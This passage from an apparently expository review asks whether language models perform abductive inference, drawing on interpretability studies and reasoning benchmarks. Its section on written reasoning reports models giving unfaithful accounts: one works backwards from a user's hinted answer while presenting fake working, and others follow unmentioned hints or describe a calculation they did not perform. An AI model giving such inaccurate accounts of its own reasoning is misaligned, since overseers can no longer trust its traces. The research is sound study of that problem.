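They report three more patients. For the first, a sudden severe headache at the gym activated features for bleeding around the brain, which led the model to suggest asking about neck stiffness. For the second, a fever with a stiff neck activated features for meningitis, which led it to suggest asking about a rash. The third was a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. But his symptoms contributed little to the features for loss of blood flow, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two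 diagnoses.

All four patients are simple cases, and the researchers chose which ones to publish. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also takes as given how the model's attention layers move information between parts of the text, so it can miss steps that happen there. The preeclampsia case therefore shows that a model can reach an answer through a diagnosis it does not write down, but not how often models do so.

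### How hard the researchers push

Suppression also has a weakness, because it can set a feature to a negative value. Features are normally zero or positive, so the model would never produce such a value by itself. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show that a feature can control a behaviour at abnormal values without normally producing that behaviour. They examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that responds to names unfamiliar to the model. The model declined to answer questions when they pushed the feature far above its usual range, but almost nothing changed when they set it to values it takes on ordinary prompts.

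Che and Li propose copying a feature's natural value from one prompt into a matching one and measuring

strength = (behaviour after copying − behaviour before copying) / (natural difference between the prompts).

Suppose a model asks about vision 80% of the time for the pregnant patient and 10% of the time for a similar patient with gallstones, and researchers copy the values of the preeclampsia features from the first case into the second. If the model then asks about vision 66% of the time, the rate has risen by 56 of the 70 percentage points between the two cases. The strength is therefore 0.8, and those features account for most of the difference. If the rate rises only to 17%, the strength is 0.1, and the model must be relying mainly on something else.

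The reverse test copies the gallstone patient's values into the pregnant patient's case. A weak result is less conclusive here, because other parts of the model may carry the same information and preserve the answer. In tests of this kind, Che and Li found high strengths for a set of 147 features that help a small model choose between "is" and "are", although the figures depended on how they wrote the new values into the network.

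Lindsey and colleagues set the preeclampsia features to negative values, so their suppression test shows only that these features *can* control the question. The graph is better evidence that they normally do, because it traces an unaltered run. The two kinds of evidence support each other, but a test at natural values would be more convincing than either.

Newer methods may make unwritten hypotheses easier to find. Anthropic research published in July 2026, and introduced in *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares part of a model's activity to the thoughts that people can report and reason with. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog post on the research, explains its main tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens measures how each pattern of activity affects later output on average across many contexts, and uses this to pick out concepts that a model is ready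 to put into words. It might detect an unwritten diagnosis, but that would not by itself explain how the model reached it. Earlier in 2026, Salimi and colleagues called for research to uncover the internal mechanisms that distinguish abduction from other kinds of inference.

### Out-of-context abduction

Preeclampsia and visual disturbances appear together in a great many medical texts, so the pregnant patient can't satisfy the third criterion. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, got round this by inventing the facts. They made up descriptions of three chatbots, two of them borrowed from earlier work:

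- Pangolin always replies in German.
- Albatross replies only "yes" or "no", and always chooses the wrong one.
- Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on questions and answers that described these chatbots, and checked by hand that the training data contained no example replies. A model could learn that Pangolin speaks German, for example, but the data included no German sentence attributed to Pangolin. The researchers then gave the model a conversation containing replies in the style of one chatbot, presented as the model's own, and asked for its name and how it behaves. The conversation didn't describe any of the chatbots, so the model had to supply the relevant facts from training, which is why the researchers call the task "out-of-context".

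In the first control, versions of the models without the special training could not identify themselves as any of the chatbots, as expected. In the second, the trained models answered the question without seeing any replies, to show which name they gave by default.

By default, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time. After one or more German replies, that rose to at least 84%, and the runner-up, Axolotl, got less than 1%. But GPT-4o failed to identify Albatross and Axolotl, and it named Axolotl less often after seeing Axolotl's replies than before. GPT-4o mini's results did not support abduction for any of the three.

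One of the six attempts succeeded, and it involved a name that GPT-4o already gave about half the time. Imran and colleagues consider whether the other names failed because they take more tokens to write, but GPT-4o also described Pangolin's behaviour more often than the others'. A simpler explanation may be that the tasks differ in difficulty. Every word of a German reply indicates German, whereas a model must detect that the answers are false to identify Albatross, and must detect first letters, which tokens tend to obscure, to identify Axolotl.

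The Pangolin result still matters because no training example connected a German sentence with the name Pangolin. GPT-4o had to get from the sentences to the general idea of replying in German, and from there to the name. Both models were better at describing the right behaviour than at giving the right name, but this is weak evidence of abduction because they could describe the behaviour just by reading the replies.

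In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to behave like Axolotl in seven rounds, with more vowels in each round. A model that had read the descriptions began half of its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model that had not read them took all seven. The first model also called itself Axolotl more often at first, but this peaked in the second round and fell below the starting level by the sixth. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting the descriptions as it learned the behaviour. The descriptions made the behaviour easier to learn, but it is less clear whether the model had worked out which chatbot it was becoming.

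Imran and colleagues propose two possible mechanisms. The model may infer a description from the replies ("this chatbot speaks German") and then recall which chatbot fits it. Or training may have stored each name close to its description, so that German replies activate both. They suggest questions that would distinguish the two, such as which chatbot would *not* have written these replies, or whether the model is named after an amphibian, as Axolotl is. They think closeness between a name and a description wouldn't be enough to answer these, and that the model would have to infer the name and then reason from it.

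Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simpler explanation for some results that look like abduction. In one task, Gemma 3 12B learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to other cities, and then had to say which real city it was. Much of the training's effect was to add a fixed list of numbers to the model's activity, which apparently steered it towards a concept it already had. When someone asks for the city's name, the model needn't go back over the distances. Training has already selected a city that fits them, so any inference happened then.

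This explanation doesn't transfer easily to Pangolin, because the model gets the evidence in the prompt, after training has finished. A fixed push towards one name could explain the 49%, but not, by itself, the rise after German replies. However, Wang and colleagues also found that a fixed addition can produce behaviour that varies with the prompt, by combining with what the network already does. To rule this out for Pangolin, someone would have to look inside the model, which Imran and colleagues recommend as future work.

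### Why the written reasoning doesn't settle it

Reading the model's written reasoning, or trace, would be much easier, but this works only if the trace is faithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the alternative as a shortcut, in which the prompt determines the answer directly and the trace contributes nothing. One way to check is to alter the trace. If a doctor changes "preeclampsia" to "gallstones" halfway through and the model still recommends asking about vision, the trace probably wasn't guiding the answer.

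Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku had written an unfaithful trace. They asked it for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had already got 4 by hand. The model can't compute that cosine unaided. Its graph showed it working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it doing the calculation that it wrote down, though both traces read like ordinary working.

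The trace can also mislead about when the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares nine open models on seven sets of problems and finds that they often commit to an answer internally before the trace reaches it, then continue writing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that this depends on the problem. They used the internal activity of two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, to predict the models' final answers. On questions that mostly need recall, the answer was predictable long before the trace revealed it, and stopping early cut token use by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On hard science questions, stopping early cut token use by at most 30%, so more of the writing seems to have been useful. When a model wrote that it was changing its mind, its internal activity usually showed a large shift as well.

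*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work that shows the same pattern. Models often follow a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, but their traces tend to be faithful when they need the reasoning to get the answer. A trace for a difficult diagnosis therefore deserves more trust than one for a textbook case, although an unusual case may still contain a hint that the model follows without mentioning it.

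A sensible trace is weak evidence that a model inferred its explanation, because the model may have written the trace after settling on the answer. The absence of a sensible trace is equally weak evidence that it did not. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the diagnosis of preeclampsia before writing anything about it. It then justified its question by saying that the case suggested preeclampsia, which matched the graph. Queloz and Beckmann discuss a case where the model's account did not match. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, but it had estimated the rough size of the sum along one route and worked out the last digit along another. Both accounts came after the answer and sound right, so only the internal evidence distinguishes them.

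### When association and inference stop being rivals

A sceptic who holds that models only generate plausible text can accept all of these findings. Pregnancy activates preeclampsia, preeclampsia activates visual disturbances, and each step is a link the model learned from text. On this view, the chain that Lindsey and colleagues found is longer than expected but still consists only of associations.

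*Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for this reply. The researchers taught five models where fictitious people live and what language a fifth of them speak. The models then worked out the language of the rest, for example that someone who lives in Paris speaks French. The researchers also tried pairings with no causal connection, such as where people live and which programming language they use. The models tended to extend these too, and might answer that a new person from the same place codes in Java. They ranked answers based on real pairings higher than answers based on invented ones, probably because their earlier training supported the real ones.

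If the only four residents you have heard about all code in Java, you might reasonably expect the fifth to do so too. That is induction from frequencies, like the garage's argument about weak batteries after a frost. Someone looking for an explanation would ask why living there should make people use Java, find no good reason, and become less confident. Association and inference give different answers here, and the models leaned towards association.

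*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) predicts that models will have similar trouble with unfamiliar causes. In its example, a man spills coffee on a remote control and later can't turn on the television. The paper argues that models often miss the connection because few texts describe it. This prediction makes the associative view testable, but the example is a poor test because people often write about spilling drinks on electronics.

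"Association" can mean a direct link from the words of the evidence to the words of the answer. In that sense it is an alternative to inference, and the preeclampsia graph is evidence against it for that prompt. The word can also mean any learned connection between internal states, which covers everything a trained network does, including any inference it performs.

Queloz and Beckmann make a related point about "pattern-matching". A doctor who accepts that a model only matches patterns must still decide whether to trust its diagnosis, so she has to separate patterns that follow the causes of disease from patterns that follow superficial cues. This reintroduces the distinction between understanding and parroting under another name. Their argument shows that calling what a model does "association" doesn't by itself settle whether the model understands, though it doesn't show that any model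 does.

The same process can be described as both association and inference when all three criteria hold: the learned links pass through a hypothesis, the answer changes with the hypothesis, and the links combine correctly for evidence that training never paired with it. Such a process performs inference by means of learned associations. A philosopher who requires the reasoner to *take* the evidence as support, as Dellsén does, could still decline to call it inference, but that objection doesn't depend on the links being associations.

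Shortcuts don't rule out inference either. Queloz and Beckmann warn against concluding that a model lacks understanding just because part of its computation is a crude rule of thumb. In the addition example, neither the rough estimate nor the last digit gives the sum, but together they give 95. It matters more whether the shortcut or the inference controls the answer when they disagree. For example, a shortcut from pregnancy and headache to disturbed vision is harmless unless a patient has the same symptoms but a different disease.

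Neither of the main experiments meets all three criteria. Lindsey and colleagues looked inside a model but used a familiar disease, while Imran and colleagues used unfamiliar facts but didn't look inside. Someone could combine the two approaches by inventing a disease and training a model only on a general description of it, for example that it weakens the grip and later dulls the sense of taste. The model would then be given the case of a patient who says she can't open jars any more, and would have to choose one question to ask her. If it asked about taste, researchers could look for features that represent the disease and replace their values with the ones they take when the model processes a patient with a different illness. If the question then changed to suit that illness, the original question would be difficult to describe as a stock response.

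## What tests of generation, selection and revision show

Examining a model's internal workings is slow, so researchers have done it for only a handful of explanations. Behavioural tests cover thousands of cases but record only what a model writes. Researchers can still use them to distinguish abilities by asking a model to propose a hypothesis, choose one from a list or revise one as evidence comes in, and then comparing the scores.

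### Naming a disease and picking it from a list

DDXPlus is a collection of patient cases for testing automatic diagnosis. In the survey *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi and colleagues used it in two ways. In the selection version, a model read a case and a numbered list of possible diagnoses, then ranked the diagnoses by replying with their numbers alone. For a patient with a fever, a wet cough and pain on breathing in, the list might contain pneumonia, bronchitis and a collapsed lung. In the generation version, the model got no list and had to write the three most likely diagnoses.

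OpenAI's GPT-5.4 put the right disease in its top three in 98.7% of cases when it ranked a supplied list, and in 63.0% when it had to come up with the candidates itself. All eleven models in the study did better with the list, by 36 to 48 percentage points.

GPT-5.4 was much better at ranking a list of diseases than at naming them, and it put the right disease first in 79.75% of cases. This is evidence against the claim that models can generate explanations but can't evaluate them. If that claim were true, a model should name diseases well but rank them not much better than chance.

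Still, the result doesn't refute Floridi and colleagues, who make a narrower claim about validating a hypothesis against reality. A model that ranks the list selects a hypothesis without testing it, as does the doctor who reads the whole file before choosing a diagnosis. The list also contains the right answer, so van Fraassen's problem of the bad lot doesn't arise.

The right disease can also reach the top three by chance. A random ranking puts it there 30% of the time with ten diseases and 60% of the time with five, so the 79.75% figure for first place is more informative.

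The gap between the two versions probably exaggerates how much harder generation is than ranking. When a model named its own diseases, a second model accepted only the exact name of the right diagnosis, a synonym or a spelling variant. An answer of "pneumonia" would score nothing if the right diagnosis in the dataset was a particular kind of pneumonia. A model that ranks the list can't make this mistake, because the list uses the dataset's own names. The ranking test also used 400 cases, while the naming test used only 200. It would help to test a model that sees the name of every disease in the dataset and picks three. If its score rose to 90%, the main problem with generation would have been vocabulary.

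Outside a test, diagnosis requires both generating possible diseases and selecting among them. Suppose a model's own three suggestions include the right disease 63% of the time, and it ranks that disease first in 80% of those cases. It would then reach the right diagnosis in 0.63 × 0.80, or about 50%, of all cases, and better ranking could not raise this above 63%. Salimi and colleagues recommend tests that run the two steps in sequence and record which step produces the errors.

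### Short stories and long mysteries

The survey also covers four selection tests that people have taken. One is ART, which includes the item about Jenny and her messy house. In another ART item, the narrator's wife has Martin Luther King Day off, and the couple later spend a relaxing evening on the couch. The model chooses between two accounts of what happened in between: they spent the day bicycling at the lake, or they did not have time to do anything. The e-CARE test is similar, but the model chooses between two possible causes of a single event.

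True Detective uses much longer stories. In one, a suit salesman called Leon watches his customers. At 10:36 he sees Louis go back into a dressing room. At 10:45 Justin goes into the fitting area with a green sweater, and at 11:04 he leaves without buying it. At 11:10 Leon finds Louis stabbed to death. Of the other suspects, Ed had left the fitting area before Leon last saw Louis alive, Gene never tried anything on, and George was placing an order at the till. So the answer is Justin, but the reader has to extract this from a long account of what each customer did and when.

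The fourth test consists of murder mysteries from a collection called MuSR. In one, a blowgun dart has killed a dancer, and there are two suspects. His cousin Clara is good at darts and was near the studio at the time. Homer owns several blowguns, but no evidence places him at the scene.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| ART (short story, two options) | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| e-CARE (one event, two causes) | 88.0% | 92.0% |
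| True Detective (long mystery) | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| MuSR (murder mystery) | 60.8% | 92.1% |

GPT-5.4 scores within about five points of the average person on the first three tests but falls far behind on MuSR, where choosing at random between Homer and Clara would be right half the time. The older GPT-4o did better on MuSR, scoring 68.0%.

These scores may reflect the instructions as much as the models. Salimi and colleagues told the models to return only the number of an option, so the models couldn't work through a timeline in writing. In *AbductionBench*, a later and larger collection by an overlapping team, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 27.5% of the time on inputs of more than 2,000 tokens when it answered directly, and 85.8% of the time when it first wrote three or four steps of reasoning. With eight steps it was right only 33.3% of the time, but the extra steps needn't have caused the errors,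 since harder cases probably lead to longer reasoning.

Newer models have also changed the comparison with people. In *AbductionBench*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 73.3% of a sample of 50 True Detective mysteries. That is clearly better than the average person, even with a sampling error of about six points, but the best human solvers get more than 80%. The same model scored 94.0% on ART. Neither study included stronger models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so the table doesn't show the limit of what current models can do.

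*AbductionBench* includes Jev, a commercial decision system that takes a question with fixed options and returns a choice with probabilities, without generating text. Jev scored 86.7% on ART, about the same as GPT-5.4 in the earlier survey, and 88.0% on e-CARE, but only 36.0% on True Detective. A system can evidently choose well between two short explanations without being able to write one, so a high score on ART is weak evidence that a model can explain things. The long mysteries in True Detective are more informative because the solver has to combine many clues.

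Even there, a score can leave out how the model reached its answer. On the department store murder, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that Justin's movements made him "a likely suspect", said it needed to check security footage that it did not have, and then answered Ed. On the blowgun case, Gemini 3.8 Flash ended its reasoning by reconsidering Homer and then answered Clara. The scoring records only that Luna was wrong and Flash was right.

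### Answering without the question

In 2024, Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave models the options from multiple-choice tests without the questions. The models still usually did better than they would have by always giving the most common answer. Memorised answers alone didn't account for this. In some cases the models could infer the missing question from the options, which is a form of abduction, though not one the tests were designed to measure.

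The ART item about the day off shows how this might happen. Someone who saw only the two options might well pick the bicycle ride, since people tell more stories about bicycle rides than about having no time to do anything. The models in that study are now old, but a test will also inflate a new model's score if the right option looks likelier even without the rest of the item.

Test makers have since tried several remedies. In one, described in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. In the wet cough case, pneumonia would be removed from the list and the model would have to reject every remaining option. They tested 16 models and report strong effects. The change brings a test closer to strong abduction, which includes accepting nothing when every candidate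 is poor. But it also makes the question harder for anyone, because rejecting every wrong answer takes more work than recognising the right one. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the model got its earlier score through shortcuts.

In *AbductionBench*, Salimi and colleagues let models choose more than one option, so a model had to judge whether each candidate was good enough instead of just picking the least bad one. Every model lost accuracy, by 10.6 points on average. The smallest, Qwen 3.5 2B, lost 27.7 points, while the 27-billion-parameter model from the same family lost about four. Small models seem to depend much more than large ones on being told that exactly one answer is right.

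Removing the options prevents shortcuts of this kind, but the test then needs a criterion for what counts as a correct explanation. The two studies by Salimi and colleagues used different criteria on ART and got very different results. In the survey, a judging model checked only whether an explanation validly linked the two observations, and it accepted 94.0% of GPT-5.4's explanations. It also preferred GPT-5.4's explanation to the human-written one in 71.3% of comparisons. In *AbductionBench*, the judging model compared each answer with a reference explanation, and the average score was 38.2%, compared with 84.5% when models chose between two options.

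Suppose a model writes that the couple spent their day off digging the garden. That would explain the evening on the couch, but it doesn't match the bicycle ride, so the second judge should mark it wrong. On ART, much of the drop could therefore come from the scoring, though *AbductionBench* concludes from it that proposing an explanation is harder than recognising one. The DDXPlus comparison is fairer, since each patient has a particular disease and a model that names a different one is wrong.

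### Invented creatures and altered rules

The stories in these tests, or many like them, may have appeared in a model's training data. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) avoids this problem by using invented subject matter. In one item, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The simplest explanation is that dalpists are rainy. A more complicated explanation, that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, accounts for the same observations.

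This item calls for a generalisation, which is closer to induction than to abduction. Other items resemble a diagnosis, because the model is given the properties of each kind of creature, is told that Amy has several of those properties, and must infer which kind Amy is.

Sun and Saparov measure how economical an answer is. If a set of hypotheses H explains every observation, its quality is

q(H) = (average number of times the explanation uses each hypothesis in H) / (the same average for the simplest set),

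and if H leaves something unexplained, its quality is 0. The rule about dalpists does the work for all three creatures, so its average is 3. Each of the clumsier hypotheses does so for only one, which gives an average of 1 and a quality of 1/3.

On the easiest items, with a shallow hierarchy and one hypothesis to find, every model scored above 80%. Deeper hierarchies with several hidden hypotheses were much harder. When the hierarchy grew from one level to two, the scores of all but one model in the main comparison fell from above 80% to below 50%, although the average number of hypotheses to find rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At four levels, where an item has about 47 background statements and 20 observations, the models still explained every observation at least 20% of the time but rarely found the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, did better than an older Llama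 model but showed the same weakness. They explained nearly all the observations on shallow hierarchies but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often.

Models sometimes reversed a rule, treating "all cats are mammals" and "all mammals are cats" as equivalent. They also sometimes offered an observation as its own explanation, as in "Amy is rainy because Amy is rainy", which is valid but explains nothing.

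Nobody has written about rainy dalpists, so the models' success on easy items is better evidence of abduction than success at diagnosing a familiar illness. The models can produce suitable hypotheses for evidence that has no stock explanation, at least for small problems. Their failures suggest they have trouble finding a rule high in the hierarchy that covers many cases at once. Worked examples helped on problems with three and four levels, but only if the examples had as many levels as the problem.

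*Elenchos*, a test from July 2026, uses formal systems instead of creatures. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) start with a system such as the lambda calculus, a small language in which every computation consists of applying functions, and sometimes secretly change one or more of its rules. The model can experiment with the system and has to decide whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones.

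Suppose a calculator returns 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, where the right answer is 14. At least two faults could explain the error. The calculator may add before it multiplies, or it may work from left to right. Entering 2 × 3 + 4 would distinguish these two, because adding first gives 14 and working from left to right gives 10. A single wrong answer is enough to reveal a fault, but identifying it requires rival hypotheses and a check that can tell them apart.

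Steiglechner and colleagues found that models often detected that a system had changed but had difficulty identifying the change. When several altered rules interacted, the models frequently identified only some of them. Letting a model reason more brought modest improvements, though the researchers call this finding preliminary.

The models compared the system's behaviour with what its rules implied, which is a real use of evidence. They had more trouble with the abductive step of inferring which rule was behind a discrepancy. A model that only produced plausible stories would be expected to show nearly the opposite pattern, easily naming a faulty rule but perhaps not noticing whether anything was wrong.

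### Abduction set beside deduction

*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares abduction with deduction directly. Its abductive syllogisms have the form of Peirce's example: all the beans from this bag are white, these beans are white, so these beans are from this bag. The paper reports that models, including versions of GPT and Llama, generally did worse on these syllogisms than on deductive ones. It also checks the models for belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

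Salimi and colleagues found a similar difference when they pooled results from three earlier studies for their survey. Median accuracy was about 80% on deductive tests, 42.5% on abductive tests and 28.8% on inductive tests. Most of the models were from GPT-4's generation, and the tests differed in much more than the kind of reasoning they required.

Results from syllogisms also call for caution because the argument about the beans, judged as deduction, commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A model that has learned to reject fallacies may therefore reject the abduction as well. A low score could then mean that the model took "does this follow?" to mean "does this follow necessarily?" The instructions would have to make very clear that a plausible hypothesis is enough.

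### Finding every hypothesis that fits

Most of these tests have a single right answer, but evidence often fits several hypotheses. A doctor who thinks of only one may never order the test that would reveal another. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how many of the possible hypotheses a model can find. It uses problems small enough for a program to list every solution, such as working out how blocks are arranged in three dimensions from limited views, or which causes could lead to which effects.

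The tests measure validity, uniqueness and recovery. Validity is the share of a model's proposals that fit the data, uniqueness is the share that aren't repeats, and recovery is the share of all the hypotheses fitting the data that the model finds. Suppose two stacks of blocks, seen from above, could each be one, two or three blocks high, so nine arrangements fit the view. If a model makes twelve proposals that all fit but only six of them are different, its validity is 100%, its uniqueness is 50% and its recovery is 6/9, or 67%.

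Chen and colleagues found that as the number of possible hypotheses grew, validity could stay high while uniqueness and recovery fell. A model can therefore keep giving sensible answers while missing a growing share of the alternatives, and someone who reads only one answer at a time would not notice.

Part of this follows from sampling. A program that picks one of the nine arrangements at random, with equal chances and regardless of its earlier picks, will on average have found 1 − (8/9)⁹, or about 65%, of them after nine tries. To do better, it has to keep track of what it has already proposed, or divide the possibilities into groups and work through each. Chen and colleagues tried a method of the second kind, which recovered some but not all of the lost coverage.

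Salimi and colleagues report a similar contrast in their survey. In AbductionRules, a model must supply one missing fact that would make a conclusion provable, and GPT-5.4 succeeded 99.6% of the time. In ProofWriter, it must list every fact that would do so on its own, and it gave exactly the right list only 21.5% of the time. With partial credit, it averaged 61.6 out of 100. The two tests differ in other ways, but evidently a model that almost always finds one explanation can still leave out others.

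### Evidence that arrives in turns

In the tests described so far, the model had all of its evidence at the start. *AbductionBench* also includes tests in which evidence arrives gradually. It tests eight language models from the GPT, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen families on 27 datasets in ten fields, from medicine to cloud computing. The evidence is fixed in 21 of the datasets, arrives in a set order in one, and depends on what the model requests in five.

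The dataset with a fixed order comes from AthenaBench, a cybersecurity test in which a model must identify the hacking group behind an attack. The model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the group's apparent motive, its techniques and earlier incidents. These arrive over four to six turns, usually four at a time. After each turn the model names one group, and it can still see all the earlier evidence and its own previous answers.

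Salimi and colleagues ran 50 of these cases on each of the eight models, or 400 episodes in all. In 78.5% of the episodes, the model named the same group at every turn. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose from 40% to 44% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 24% to 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and it did not change for the other six models.

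The model usually stuck to its first answer even when that answer was wrong. The final scores imply that only 79 of the 400 episodes ended with the right group and that 74 began with it. Of the about 326 episodes that began with a wrong answer, the model corrected seven, or roughly 2%, after seeing later evidence. In at least 242 episodes, it named the same wrong group throughout.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the first explanation and fail to update it. This is a plausible reading of their figures, and it agrees with the flight-booking experiment in which untrained models barely responded to a traveller's choices. But at least three other things could produce the same figures.

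A model may not have learned which hacking group uses a certain technique, in which case more evidence about the technique won't help. The early evidence may also be the most informative. Nobody arranged the later items to count against the first suspect, so a good investigator might have little reason to switch. And because the model names only one group per turn, the test can't detect smaller changes in confidence. A model whose confidence in a suspect fell from 60% to 35% could still name that suspect.

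The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning for these runs, or set it to the minimum for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it can't be turned off. The result therefore describes models answering more or less immediately, and models that reason at length before each answer might revise more often. The researchers also ran each case only once per model.

A model can revise its answers often and still be wrong. Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and never named the right group. A better test would include cases in which early evidence favours one group and later evidence clearly favours another, along with matching cases in which the later evidence only confirms the first group. A model that weighs evidence should change its answer in the first kind of case and keep it in the second.

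### Choosing what to ask

In the five interactive datasets, a model also has to decide what evidence to look for. In the four medical ones, the model questions a simulated patient or examiner, or orders tests, before giving a diagnosis. In the fifth, Cloud-OpsBench, the model uses software tools to find the cause of a fault in a cloud computing system.

The scores were low. The best result on any of the five tests was 58.0%, by Gemini 3.8 Flash on one that imitates an oral medical exam. No model got above 10.0% on the cloud faults, and four of the eight got none right. Here too, the models had little or no built-in reasoning.

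DDXPlus is one of the five, and the models on average found the right disease in only 32.5% of cases when they had to ask for the symptoms. GPT-5.4's 79.75% with the whole file came from a different study with a different model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Oddly, Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smallest models, came first in the interactive version with 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the best average across the whole collection, got 22%. A program answers each model's questions by searching the patient's questionnaire for matching words, so a sensible question in unusual wording could bring back the wrong answer. The test may therefore partly measure how closely a model's wording matches the questionnaire's.

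The questions may be more informative than the diagnoses. A judging model labelled each question or action as relevant or irrelevant to the right answer. The 35% of episodes that opened with a relevant one ended in the right answer 39.7% of the time, against 16.6% for the rest. Every model showed this difference. The share of relevant actions fell as the episodes went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 37% to 18% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of that fall happens because easy cases end early, leaving the hard ones for the later turns.

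A model that already suspects the right disease will naturally ask about it and will usually be right in the end, so a good first question may not be what leads to the right diagnosis. The judge also knew the answer, which might have affected how it rated the questions. For example, it is reasonable to ask about a stiff neck to rule out meningitis even if the patient turns out to have flu, but a judge looking for relevance to flu might mark that question down. A fairer measure would compare how much each question could be expected to narrow the possibilities when the model asked it.

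The card game Eleusis makes that kind of measurement easier, because researchers can see whether a model plays cards that could prove its hypothesis wrong. In a benchmark by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the model plays cards and is told whether each one obeys a hidden rule, such as that odd and even ranks must alternate. It chooses when to guess the rule. Suppose the accepted cards so far are a red three, a black six and a red nine. Odd and even ranks alternate, but so do the colours, so either pattern could be the rule. Playing a red two next would separate the two hypotheses, because it continues the rank pattern but breaks the colour pattern. A black two would be accepted under either rule.

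### What a pass or a failure is evidence for

A good score is evidence of an ability only to the extent that a system without the ability would have scored worse. Jev matches language models on ART without writing any explanations, so a good ART score isn't evidence that a model constructs explanations. On True Detective, Gemini 3.8 Flash did twice as well as Jev, and cues in the options are much less likely to explain that result. A high score on tests with invented creatures is stronger evidence still, because a model can't have learned the answers from stories.

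Failures are also ambiguous, because a model that can infer explanations may still fail if it lacks a fact, if the judge wanted one particular wording, or if the researchers turned off its reasoning. A single failure can't show why the model failed. A failure is much more informative when the same model passes a similar task. In *Elenchos*, models that noticed the altered behaviour must have understood the system to some extent, so ignorance of the system can't fully explain why they failed to find the altered rule. When GPT-5.4 explains every fact about the dalpists but misses the simplest rule, the strange words are probably not the cause.

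A model's score of 42.9% doesn't show that it can't perform abduction. The average person solves fewer than half of the True Detective mysteries, and nobody concludes from this that people can't perform abduction.

The evidence for strong abduction is mixed. Models compare supplied explanations well, at least when the correct one is included, and this is part of what accepting the best explanation requires. They are worse at rejecting a list of explanations that are all bad, and at giving up a preferred explanation when later evidence counts against it, though the tests of these abilities are fewer and less well controlled.

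Very few tests check a hypothesis against new cases. *AbductionBench*, by Salimi and colleagues, compares 25 published test formats by what they measure. Only three directly score how well a model's own hypothesis holds up on cases not used to form it, and only one scores whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model could pass nearly all of the others without making a prediction that might have failed.

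## Whether models can form new hypotheses

When a model names the right disease or finds an altered rule, it arrives at something the test's writer already knew. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is interested in hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet. He argues that a language model with all the knowledge available to Einstein could not have come up with general relativity, his theory of gravity.

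The "jump" in his title, *LLMs can't jump*, comes from a letter in which Einstein drew discovery as a cycle. It starts from sense experience, jumps by intuition to a set of axioms, and then moves by logic to consequences that scientists can compare with experience. To explain what is special about the jump, Zahavy borrows a scheme from Peirce that treats every inference as a rearrangement of a rule, a case and a result:

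| | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Weak batteries make engines slow (rule); this battery is weak (case) | This engine is slow (result) |
| Induction | These batteries are weak (cases); their engines are slow (results) | Weak batteries make engines slow (rule) |
| Abduction | Weak batteries make engines slow (rule); this engine is slow (result) | This battery is weak (case) |

He then adds that abduction can produce a new rule. He needs this because Einstein's idea was a rule about all of physics. But induction produces rules too, so the scheme alone can't show that Einstein's step was abduction. That conclusion depends on a separate argument that Einstein had too little data for induction.

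Unlike Floridi and colleagues, Zahavy thinks models cannot form new hypotheses. He does trust them with long derivations, although Højer doubts that their logic is reliable. Zahavy thinks a modern model given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, including its prediction for the orbit of Mercury.

### The case of general relativity

In 1907, while writing a review of his 1905 theory of special relativity, Einstein wanted to extend it from observers moving at constant velocity to accelerating ones. He then had what he later called his "happiest thought", that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. In a related thought experiment, a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through empty space lets go of several objects. The floor rushes up to meet them, and to her they all seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein concluded that someone inside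 the lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration, which is the equivalence principle.

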